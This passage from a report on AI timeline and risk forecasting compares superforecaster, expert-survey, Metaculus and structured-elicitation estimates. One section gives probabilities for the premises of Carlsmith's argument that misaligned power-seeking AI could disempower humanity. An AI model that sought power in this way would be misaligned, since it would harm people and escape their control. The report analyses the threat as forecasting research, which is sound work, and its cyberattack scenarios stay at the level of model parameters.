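The survey answers are also hard to reconcile. The superforecasters' median was 3.75% for transformative AI by 2070 but only 3% for the same jump in GDP by 2100, even though the later deadline should make the probability at least as high. About 26% of them thought artificial general intelligence was at least 50% likely to arise by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years.

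During the tournament itself, the superforecasters' median date for an "advanced AI" that could pass four specified tests was 2060, and they gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that artificial general intelligence exists. A modeller could accurately cite superforecasters in support of either the 2060 date or a 96% chance that nothing transformative happens by 2070.

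### The same exercise on Epoch AI's model

In May 2023 Epoch AI published its Direct Approach, a timeline model with much the same structure as Cotra's. It combines investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress with an estimate of the computation required. Epoch AI bases that estimate on scaling laws rather than on the brain. Scaling laws are measured relationships between training computation and a model's errors.

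Hadshar replaced Epoch AI's figures for algorithmic progress, current spending and growth in spending with answers from the XPT. This time she could use ranges, because the model accepts them. She gives algorithmic progress in orders of magnitude, which the table converts to yearly multiples.

| | Epoch AI's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
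| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Algorithmic progress | ×1.6 to ×4.5 a year | ×1.2 to ×1.6 a year | ×1.4 to ×1.7 a year |
| Median year for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |

Growth in spending was again the most influential input, closely followed by algorithmic progress. The ranges aren't quite comparable, since Epoch AI's are 80% intervals and the tournament's go from the forecasters' median 5th percentile to their median 95th. Hadshar also gives another version of Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress, ×2.2 to ×5.6 a year. The results vary slightly from run to run, so she averaged five runs.

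The tournament's forecasts of algorithmic progress looked optimistic compared with Cotra's assumptions, but the same forecasts look pessimistic compared with Epoch AI's. This is because Epoch AI drew on newer research, some of it published after the tournament closed, that found much faster progress.

The model still used its own hardware prices and estimate of the computation required. With the superforecasters' answers, it gives a median of 2065, whereas Cotra's model gives about 2090. Much of that 25-year difference must come from the modellers' choices rather than the superforecasters' opinions. The gap between the model's output and the forecasters' own view is also wider. For 2070, the model gives 53% with the superforecasters' answers, compared with their own forecast of 3.75%, and 65% with the experts' answers, compared with their own 16%.

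### Testing an argument premise by premise

Outside forecasters can also put probabilities on the steps of an argument. Joe Carlsmith, of Open Philanthropy, had written a report on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He broke the question into six premises, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them to get about 5%. Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, had a group of them review the report and make their own estimates. Carlsmith compares the answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

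| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build the relevant kind of AI by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do at least $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until humanity has lost all power | 40% | 5% |
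| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, as each side estimated it | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought each of the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did, and the product of those three is 42% with their numbers and 21% with his. Their final figure was lower than his because they were more optimistic about what happens after somebody deploys a misaligned system.

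Replacing one number at a time shows which disagreement changes the total most. If Carlsmith adopted only the superforecasters' 5% for the loss of all human power, his total would fall from 5% to 0.6%. Adopting only their figure for the last premise would lower it to about 2%. If he used their first three numbers and kept his own last three, his total would double to about 10%.

The superforecasters' medians for the separate premises don't multiply to their overall estimate, either. The product is about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave directly. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the product of medians can differ from the median of the products. But the premise estimates may also be too low. When an argument has many premises, people are known to forget to assume that all the earlier ones are true, which lowers their numbers. Good Judgment asked the reviewers in its survey whether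 they had done this.

Carlsmith changed his view only a little. He found few of the written arguments persuasive, doubted how far to defer to superforecasters on long-range questions, and had already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he was. He also saw the last premise as largely a matter of ethics, on which a good forecasting record gives no special authority. His doubt about deferring on long-range questions seems fair. He acknowledged the risk in saying he had already allowed for other people's views, admitting that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident, lower numbers ought to make him less so.

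These superforecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, about three times the 13% from the XPT survey. The definitions may have differed, and the later group made its final forecasts months after ChatGPT's release. An analyst who cites superforecasters on this question should specify which group made the forecast.

### What later measurements show

Several years of data are now available for checking the model's inputs, except the amount of computation that transformative AI requires. In 2026 Scott Alexander reviewed the model's record in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He relied on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, which compared Davidson's takeoff model with Epoch AI's data. In those data, effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, because the computation used in training grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithms became 3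 times as efficient each year. Cotra and Davidson had expected the two combined to produce only 3.6-fold growth a year.

The 3.6 figure must be an average of Cotra's assumptions over time. She assumed spending would double every six months, or quadruple each year, until a training run cost a billion dollars in 2025. From 2025 onwards, her three rates multiply to growth of between 2.1 and 2.5 times a year, and the superforecasters' rates multiply to about 2.0 times a year.

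Alexander describes the model as having to cross about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute. At a constant yearly multiple g, this takes

years = 12 / log10(g).

The crossing would take about 22 years if g = 3.6 and about 12 years if g = 10.7. Counting from 2020, it would end in 2042 or 2032. At the superforecasters' long-run rate of 2.0, it would take 40 years.

More recent data give an even shorter time, but they also show the problem with extrapolating a constant rate that far. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute needed to develop a model of a given capability falls 3-fold each year. Effective compute therefore grows 15-fold a year, which would cover twelve orders of magnitude in about ten years. Over the same period, the cost of training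 has grown 3.5-fold a year. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million, according to one XPT team, so after ten years of such growth a single training run would cost well over $1 trillion, several times Cotra's ceiling of 1% of GDP. Unless algorithms improve faster, growth in effective compute has to slow before it covers the twelve orders of magnitude.

When Crox reran Davidson's model with updated figures, it gave a date of about 2030. Alexander attributes this to Epoch AI's growth rates, but Crox had also lowered the amount of computation required, reasoning that existing AI systems could already do a small share of AI research. Faster growth accounts for only about half of the shift. The rest comes from Crox's judgement about existing systems, which is much harder to check than the growth rates.

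On spending, Cotra did better than the superforecasters. Epoch AI put the largest training run of 2023 at $60 million, already above the superforecasters' $35 million for 2024. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months for the largest AI models*, estimate a trend equivalent to 2.8-fold growth a year. Extending the $60 million at that rate, or at Epoch AI's newer 3.5-fold, gives $170 million to $210 million for 2024 and $480 million to $740 million for 2025. These are extrapolations, not the costs of particular runs, but they suggest that Cotra's $1 billion for 2025 was too high by a factor of up to two and the superforecasters' figure for 2024 was too low by a factor of five or six. They also imply that the largest run had passed $300 million by 2025, a level the superforecasters' medians reach only in 2050.

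Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Cotra had assumed 1.32-fold growth, and the superforecasters 1.18-fold. So for the two inputs that caused most of the shift to 2090, the original model already assumed growth that was too slow, and the outside forecasts that replaced those assumptions were even slower.

Algorithmic progress is the exception. The measured rate is about 3-fold a year, which is closer to the superforecasters' 1.54 than to Cotra's 1.22 to 1.41. But the superforecasters don't deserve much credit, because they were predicting progress in image classification. Cotra's correction for narrow tasks, which she applied to her own data, would lower their forecast to 1.29, in the middle of her range.

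Cotra's correction seems to have been a mistake. Her main source was a study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown (2020), in which the computation needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months, or fell 1.7-fold a year. She assumed a slower rate because she expected progress on general abilities to be harder. Alexander reports that later research found efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, where much room for improvement remains, than on easy ones like AlexNet's. Without the correction, her estimate would still have been well below 3, but closer to it than either set of inputs. She had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other major part of the model.

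Alexander considers this the decisive error and thinks that correcting it alone would have brought the model very close to current expectations. Hadshar had found that changing the rate of algorithmic progress hardly affected the output, but she only varied it between 1.54 and 1.29, the values people took seriously at the time, so her test could not show what would happen at 3.

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised Cotra's model for treating algorithmic efficiency and the price of computation as single fixed values, which made the result look more certain than it was. Using ranges instead would have helped only if they were wide enough. In Hadshar's rerun of the Direct Approach, the superforecasters' range for algorithmic progress stopped at 1.6-fold a year, so even thousands of random draws from it would almost never have reached the rate Epoch AI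 later measured.

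## Surveys, expert panels and crowd forecasts

Hadshar could replace only the inputs that XPT participants had forecast. Modellers who want a date for human-level AI, or a probability of disaster, have more forecasts to choose from. The latest median dates are 2042 from AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers, 2050 from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, and 2032 from volunteer forecasters on Metaculus. Each date refers to a different kind of AI, and the 2050 date depends on a condition that is easy to overlook.

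### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

AI Impacts is a research project under Katja Grace, who has led its surveys of AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth set of results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, although the researchers had answered in December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. It received 2,052 answers, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

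The main question in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were asked to assume that science would continue without serious disruption. Some gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, while others gave the probability of HLMI within fixed numbers of years. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The published median is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

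This median comes from averaging respondents' probability curves, so it is not the date that the typical respondent has in mind. Suppose one researcher gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives it 10%. The average is 50%, so the pair's median is 2040, though one of them expects HLMI well before then and the other well after. Averaging can also change the answer noticeably. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey, gives a headline figure of about 120 years for a 50% chance of full automation of labour, based on averaged curves. The median respondent's own answer was 100 years.

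Median probabilities for separate outcomes may also not add up to 100%, even when each person's answers do. In the same survey, researchers divided 100% between five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad. The medians were 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%, which add up to 80%. To use them as the probabilities of five scenarios, a modeller would have to rescale them or go back to the individual answers.

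| Survey | Respondents | HLMI, 50% chance by | All occupations automatable, 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

*Portfolio* gives 2059 instead of 2060 as the 2022 survey's forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a difference too small to matter. Respondents expected HLMI in 45 years in the first survey, 38 in the second (2022) and 18 in the fourth, so about three-quarters of the change came after 2022. Respondents have no financial reason to be accurate, since nobody will score an answer about 2042 for many years.

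### Tasks, occupations and other wordings

The full-automation dates in the last column of the table give reason for caution about using the HLMI dates in the column before it. In 2023, the median date for full automation was 69 years later than the one for HLMI. But occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too. The date for full automation should therefore be no later than the date for HLMI.

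Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the question asks when all occupations will be fully automatable, which depends on capability rather than adoption. AI Impacts' researchers say it is unclear why the gap is so large, and suggest that differences in definition and phrasing contribute. The respondents may have found it easier to imagine a machine doing any given task than replacing a judge or a priest.

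The gap between the HLMI and full automation forecasts is smaller at the early end of the distribution than at the median. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037. So the wording affects a risk model less if the model depends on the chance of very early arrival than if it starts from the median.

Sarma and colleagues report that the way a question is asked can shift the forecast date by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. That is about as large as the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys. The shift between those surveys is still evidence that respondents' views changed, because both asked nearly identical questions, but a modeller shouldn't treat a ten-year gap between two different surveys as a disagreement about AI.

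AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling answers to the two questions and never reducing them to a single year. The pooled answers give a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. For a model that draws its inputs at random, this range reflects researchers' uncertainty better than 2047 with a few years on either side. However, respondents answered the two questions inconsistently, and averaging doesn't show which answer they would keep if someone pointed out the conflict.

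Researchers give a much earlier date when the definition is easier to meet. In early October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, which puts the median answer at three to five years. The sample is small, but sampling differences could not plausibly lead a fifth of researchers to say that machines already outperform people at every task.

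### LEAP's date for AGI

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks the same people new questions in repeated waves. *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median for each group and publishes an analysis of participants' written reasons. LEAP's expert median therefore covers a wider range of professions than the median from the AI Impacts survey, whose respondents publish machine learning research.

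The institute asks for ranges as well as central forecasts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, divide the variation in the experts' forecasts into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between experts' central forecasts

About half the variance comes from disagreement between the experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. A modeller who uses only the spread of the experts' central forecasts, or only a typical expert's range, therefore leaves out about half the variance. If the distribution were bell-shaped, this would make the modeller's range about 29% too narrow.

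In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AGI would exist. It set a high bar for AGI, which has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts gave a median probability of 80% that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

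A modeller can't enter 2050 as a plain median, because the 50% applies only to the futures in which AGI arrives in time. The chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly

0.80 × 0.50 = 40%.

The unconditional median is the year by which the overall chance of AGI reaches 50%, which is where the conditional distribution reaches 0.50/0.80, or 62.5%. If the conditional distribution's 75th percentile were 2070, for example, a straight line between that point and the conditional median of 2050 would put the unconditional median at about 2060. A forecaster who gave AGI less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 would have no unconditional median this century, but could still give a conditional median of 2050.

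In a simulation, the modeller can respect the condition by first drawing whether AGI arrives before 2100, with a probability of 80%, and drawing a date only if it does. Treating 2050 as an unconditional median would raise the probability of arrival by 2050 from 40% to 50%, and any expected loss proportional to it by a quarter. The 40% is approximate because it is the product of the medians of two separate answers. The remaining 20% also includes futures in which AGI exists but most of the panel disputes that it does.

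LEAP's definition of AGI excludes physical work, so it looks easier to achieve in that respect than HLMI, yet the LEAP panel forecasts a later date. This may be due to the panel's composition or to the requirement that AI beat the 90th percentile. Nobody has asked the same people both questions, so the two effects are hard to separate.

### LEAP's forecasts of harm

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a later wave, from May and June 2026. The panel forecast the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public.

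The 2035 estimate is again conditional. If such an event happens by 2050, experts and superforecasters both give a 50% chance that it happens by 2035. Multiplying this by each group's probability of an event by 2050 gives an overall chance by 2035 of 31% for experts and 35% for superforecasters, well below 50%. The threshold is also hard to use in a risk model, which needs a severity as well as a probability. A train crash with 50 deaths and a cyberattack that costs $100 billion both meet it, so there is no single loss to multiply by the experts' 62%.

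For larger disasters, the institute described possible states of AI in 2030 and asked for forecasts in each. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks. A catastrophe here means that over a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert gives these probabilities of one that AI causes:

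| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute summarises the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is more than twelve. In the rapid scenario, the median expert also gives a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. The institute calculated AI's share of the total risk for each respondent, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

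To combine the conditional forecasts into one probability, a modeller has to weight them by the probability of each scenario. LEAP's figures for the scenarios measure something different. In an earlier wave, the panel forecast what percentage of panellists would later choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI in 2030. The experts' average for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute first presented such figures as the probabilities of the scenarios, but restored the original wording after readers objected.

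The readers were right to object. One forecaster could answer 23% because she is sure that about a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid", and another because she sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will. Only the second thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance. A modeller who needs scenario weights has to get them elsewhere, or report the slow and rapid results separately. One critic also argued that even the slow scenario assumed very capable AI. If so, the forecasts leave out futures in which AI is less capable.

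The cybercrime forecasts are more directly usable because they concern a quantity that the FBI publishes every year. Reported losses were $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, with a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion in the rapid case. These medians imply yearly growth of about 14% and 22%, compared with about 27% from 2022 to 2025, so the median expert expects growth to slow even if AI progress is rapid. A modeller who uses $70 billion as a pessimistic assumption would therefore be assuming lower losses than if the recent trend continued, which would give almost $90 billion.

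The scenarios also affected the experts' forecasts for 2026, although the year was nearly half over and the scenarios describe 2030. The experts forecast losses of $25 billion in the slow scenario and $31 billion in the rapid one. This gap is reasonable if rapid progress by 2030 would mean that AI is already more useful to criminals than it seems. But it also means that the difference between the scenarios' forecasts isn't purely the effect of future AI progress, and the institute claims only to have partially identified that effect.

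The exact wording of a question can decide how it resolves. Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. Someone modelling how governments respond to dangerous AI would probably want to count it.

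### Metaculus

On Metaculus, anyone with an account can forecast and revise as often as they like. The site combines the forecasts into a median that gives more weight to recent ones. It scores participants once a question resolves, and they earn points and a public record rather than a salary or fee. On July 26, 2026, its question list showed a median of August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the first "general AI system" (about 1,900).

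Both questions resolve according to specified tests. The weaker one requires a single system that can pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person), solve language puzzles that need common sense, do well on the mathematics section of a US college admission exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The stronger one requires a system that can pass a harder, two-hour Turing test, score highly on academic questions in many subjects, solve programming problems, and assemble a model car from written instructions.

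These criteria are less open to dispute than "every task" or the agreement of a panel, but they are also narrower. A system could pass all four of the harder tests and still be a poor accountant. A modeller who uses 2032 as the date when AI can replace office workers therefore has to argue that AI will pass the tests and become able to do those jobs at about the same time. This argument was easier to make before 2023, when few people had seen an AI system with excellent exam results and uneven performance at work.

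Metaculus forecasters moved further than the researchers did. Sarma and colleagues report that the site's forecasts for weak and strong AGI had fallen from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, even where the criteria include robotics. If the five-year figure, which implies a date of about 2030, refers to the stronger question, then by July 2026 the median had moved about two years later and was a little over six years away, no nearer than a year before. These comparisons are approximate because the figures are rounded.

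### Percentages and odds

AI Impacts' most quoted result is the probability its survey respondents give that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In 2024, according to Portfolio, the mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. About half of the respondents said at least 10%, and about a quarter said at least 25%.

The mean is nearly twice the median because a minority gave very high answers, so a modeller has to decide whether to use the mean, which gives those answers more weight, or the median, which limits their influence. The question also has no deadline, so a model of losses up to 2035 can't use the answer without assuming when the disaster would happen. Spreading a 10% risk over 20 years gives about ten times the yearly risk of spreading it over 200.

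Changing the wording made little difference this time, although every version asked for a percentage. The combined answers to three versions of the 2024 question have a mean of 18.2%, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods also says that four wordings produced similar answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested another format in connection with the XPT. It asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. A follow-up survey of people from the same sample gave examples of very low-probability events and asked for odds of the form "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million. With a world population of 8 billion, the first median implies 400 million expected deaths and the second about 530.

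A reader in the discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* took this as evidence of anchoring in the psychological sense, where people's estimates are drawn towards a number they have just seen. This is unrelated to the anchors that modellers choose. A percentage scale draws people towards whole numbers between 1 and 99, so someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may write 1% because it looks like the smallest answer available. The examples in the follow-up could equally have drawn people towards tiny numbers. Because the institute changed the format and added examples at the same time, the comparison can't show which change had the larger effect, or which median is closer to what the graduates believed.

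The same reader asked whether the estimates of experts and superforecasters would shift as easily. They probably wouldn't shift by a factor of 750,000. In the XPT, the superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI was 0.38%, so they were willing to go below 1%. But it isn't safe to assume that experience removes the effect, and *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists better methods of eliciting low probabilities among the institute's research aims. Until such methods exist, a figure like LEAP's 0.08% for 2030 is best entered in a model as a range that covers at least a factor of ten in each direction. Forecasts of dates, and probabilities near 50%, are much less vulnerable to the effect.

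### Who answers, and what a change in the answers means

Nine out of ten researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2024 didn't respond. If everyone had answered, the share who put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more could in principle have been anywhere from 5%, if none of the nonrespondents gave such an answer, to 95%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but narrowing the range takes evidence about the nonrespondents. In 2023 the team found that most of the groups it compared had responded at similar rates. This is some evidence against bias from the traits the team could observe, but people who worry about AI may still be more likely to answer a questionnaire about it.

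*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much a self-selected group's estimates can differ from those of surveyed researchers. Before the event at Harvard University, the audience answered a question adapted from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Their median fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the researchers in that survey. Selection can't explain the whole gap, because the organisers also added a qualification to the question and offered bands instead of a blank space, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the two surveys. Still, a modeller who found only the Harvard figure would start from a risk about ten times higher.

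Selection may also bias the surveys in the other direction. The AI Impacts team thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it samples from. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies. If the same holds for timelines, adding the missing company researchers would move the 2042 forecast earlier. Company researchers know more about unpublished systems, but their careers, and often their shares, depend on rapid progress, so it isn't obvious that a modeller should want more of them in the sample.

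Repeated survey questions can show the direction of change despite selection bias, provided the selection stays the same. If a survey attracts unusually worried people every year, the bias largely cancels out when one year's figure is subtracted from another. AI Impacts drew its 2022 sample from two venues and its 2023 sample from six, so the 13-year shift between those surveys is measured across somewhat different populations. The five-year shift from 2023 to 2024 is smaller but a better comparison, because the team used six venues both times. Revisions do not all go in one direction, since the forecast date for full automation moved later between 2016 and 2022.

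A change in survey forecasts is stronger evidence when different groups' forecasts change in the same direction. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts from five kinds of expert and finds that all five shortened their estimates in recent years, though it considers none of them especially reliable. A change in who responds to AI Impacts' survey would not easily explain this. A modeller who still relies on the 2060 date from 2022 therefore has good reason to replace it.

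However, the direction of past revisions doesn't justify moving the date further. A forecaster who expects her median to be five years earlier next year should already have changed it. If a group's revisions are predictable, its members are reacting too slowly to the evidence, and a modeller who thinks so needs to say what evidence they are missing. LEAP is better suited to finding this out than surveys that draw a new sample of researchers each time, because it can question the same people again and compare their written reasons. It first did this in spring 2026, when it repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040.

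## Structured elicitation of model parameters

Surveys and standing panels cover dates, disasters and broad trends. Risk modellers often need a much narrower estimate, such as the chance that a criminal gang with a particular AI system could write working malware. No survey covers this, and nobody has recorded enough attempts to measure it, so modellers recruit a few specialists and question them through structured elicitation. A good procedure can keep one confident person from dominating the group and show where experts have understood a question differently, but it can't make up for evidence that none of them has.

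### Delphi rounds and the IDEA protocol

Researchers at RAND developed the best-known procedure, the Delphi method, in the 1950s. The experts read the same briefing, and each independently gives an estimate with written reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of where they agree and disagree, including the reasons given for outlying estimates. The experts revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the estimates stabilize. Because the summary is anonymous, people can change their minds without embarrassment, and a senior expert can't prevail because of rank.

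Structured elicitation is slow and can be expensive. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) estimates that a typical three-round study takes three to four months, with experts who may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. For one assessment of five American nuclear power plants, several hundred experts spent years estimating hundreds of parameters.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is similar to Delphi but shorter. Each expert first investigates the question and makes a private estimate. The group then discusses the estimates with a facilitator, and each expert privately makes a second one. Finally, the analyst combines the second estimates mathematically. The discussion helps experts share evidence and notice where they interpreted the question differently, but they don't have to agree on an estimate. For example, half of them might have thought "access"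 meant access to one computer, and the other half access to the whole network.

For each quantity, an expert using the IDEA protocol gives four answers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and her percentage confidence that the true value lies between the two bounds. People asked for a 90% range usually make it too narrow, and letting them state their own confidence is meant to reduce that error.

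The analyst may then want everyone's ranges on the same footing. Suppose an expert's bounds are 20% and 50%, her best guess is 30%, and she is 60% confident. To turn this into an 80% range, the analyst can stretch each side by 80/60:

lower bound = 30 − (30 − 20) × 80/60 = 17%

upper bound = 30 + (50 − 30) × 80/60 = 57%

The stretching is only a convention, and it assumes that the expert's 60% ranges contain the true value 60% of the time. Neither Delphi nor IDEA requires anyone to check this.

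### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk analysis, designed a procedure that checks experts' calibration. In his classical model, the experts also answer seed questions, whose answers only the analyst knows. For each seed question, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four bands, and if the expert is well calibrated, the true answer should fall in the bands 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time, respectively.

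The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by bad luck, miss these shares by at least as much as this expert did. With N seed questions, expected shares p and observed shares s, the analyst calculates

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

and looks the result up in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The information score measures how narrow the expert's ranges are compared with a broad range that covers everybody's answers. The weight is

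weight = calibration score × information score, if the calibration score reaches a cut-off, and 0 otherwise.

The analyst then divides each weight by the total so that the weights add up to 1. In the following invented example, three experts answered 20 seed questions. A perfect record would have 1, 9, 9 and 1 true answers in the four bands, and the cut-off is 0.05.

| Expert | True answers in each band | Calibration | Information | Product | Final weight |
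|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 0.8 | 0.78 | 46% |
| Ben | 2, 7, 9, 2 | 0.57 | 1.6 | 0.91 | 54% |
| Carla | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.5 | 0.015 | 0% |

Carla gives the narrowest ranges, but eight of the 20 true answers fall outside them when only two should, so she gets no weight. Ben is slightly less well calibrated than Ana, but his ranges are narrow enough that he gets more weight, 0.54 to her 0.46. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla then put the chance of more than 100 attacks next year at 40%, 20% and 90%. The weighted answer is 0.46 × 40% + 0.54 × 20% = 29%, while a simple average would be 50%.

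Cooke and others have tested this weighting on dozens of elicitations in fields such as nuclear safety, volcanology and public health. Many of the experts were badly overconfident. Performance weights usually did better than equal weights, though by less on seed questions that the researchers hadn't used to set the weights. Sometimes the choice of weights makes little difference. Bamber and colleagues used Cooke's model in 2019 to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level, and Lorenz and Fritz find that the performance-weighted median for 2050 under strong warming was close to the equally weighted one.

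Good seed questions about AI are hard to find. An analyst could test security experts on last year's ransom payments, but an expert who knows the criminal market well may still be a poor judge of how AI will change it. Questions about unpublished results from uplift studies would test that judgment more directly, if there were enough of those results.

### A pilot with one parameter

The first attempt to apply structured elicitation to the link between capability benchmarks and harm was small. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked security experts how likely attackers with an AI system of a given ability were to succeed at one step of a cyberattack, developing malware. The assumed chance without AI was 25%.

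The pilot used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles, to describe the AI's ability. Experts saw five puzzles of increasing difficulty and, for each, imagined that it was the hardest one the AI could solve. Their answers produced a curve that converts a Cybench score into a probability, so a modeller can look up the probability for later AI systems without reconvening the experts.

Two panels answered, and both gave higher probabilities for harder puzzles. But the second panel's estimates were consistently lower, by an average of 16.6 percentage points according to Lorenz and Fritz, which is a large gap for a probability that starts at 25%. A modeller with only one panel would have missed this gap, because disagreement within a panel doesn't show how much its estimates would differ from those of another equally qualified panel. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates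 Through Expert Elicitation* recommends more participants, longer discussion and further rounds, and offers its curve only for indicative estimates.

### A ransomware model from start to finish

The same research organisation, SaferAI, published a much larger exercise in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of attack. Each model estimates a yearly loss in dollars:

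loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If AI raised all four factors by half, the loss would be about five times as high, because 1.5⁴ is 5.06. Moderate changes in several factors can therefore affect the loss more than a large change in one.

SaferAI classified attacks by attacker, target and method, which gave 560 possible combinations. The team picked nine of these as scenarios, with the help of four security experts. The scenarios range from an amateur who diverts invoices by phishing to a leading state's hackers who steal missile designs. The team preferred attacks that had been common in the past, and only included those in which it expected AI to be of some help.

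Human experts later made estimates for a scenario in which a ransomware gang attacks a small business. The gang, which has about ten people and around $1 million to spend, breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a web application. It copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands money.

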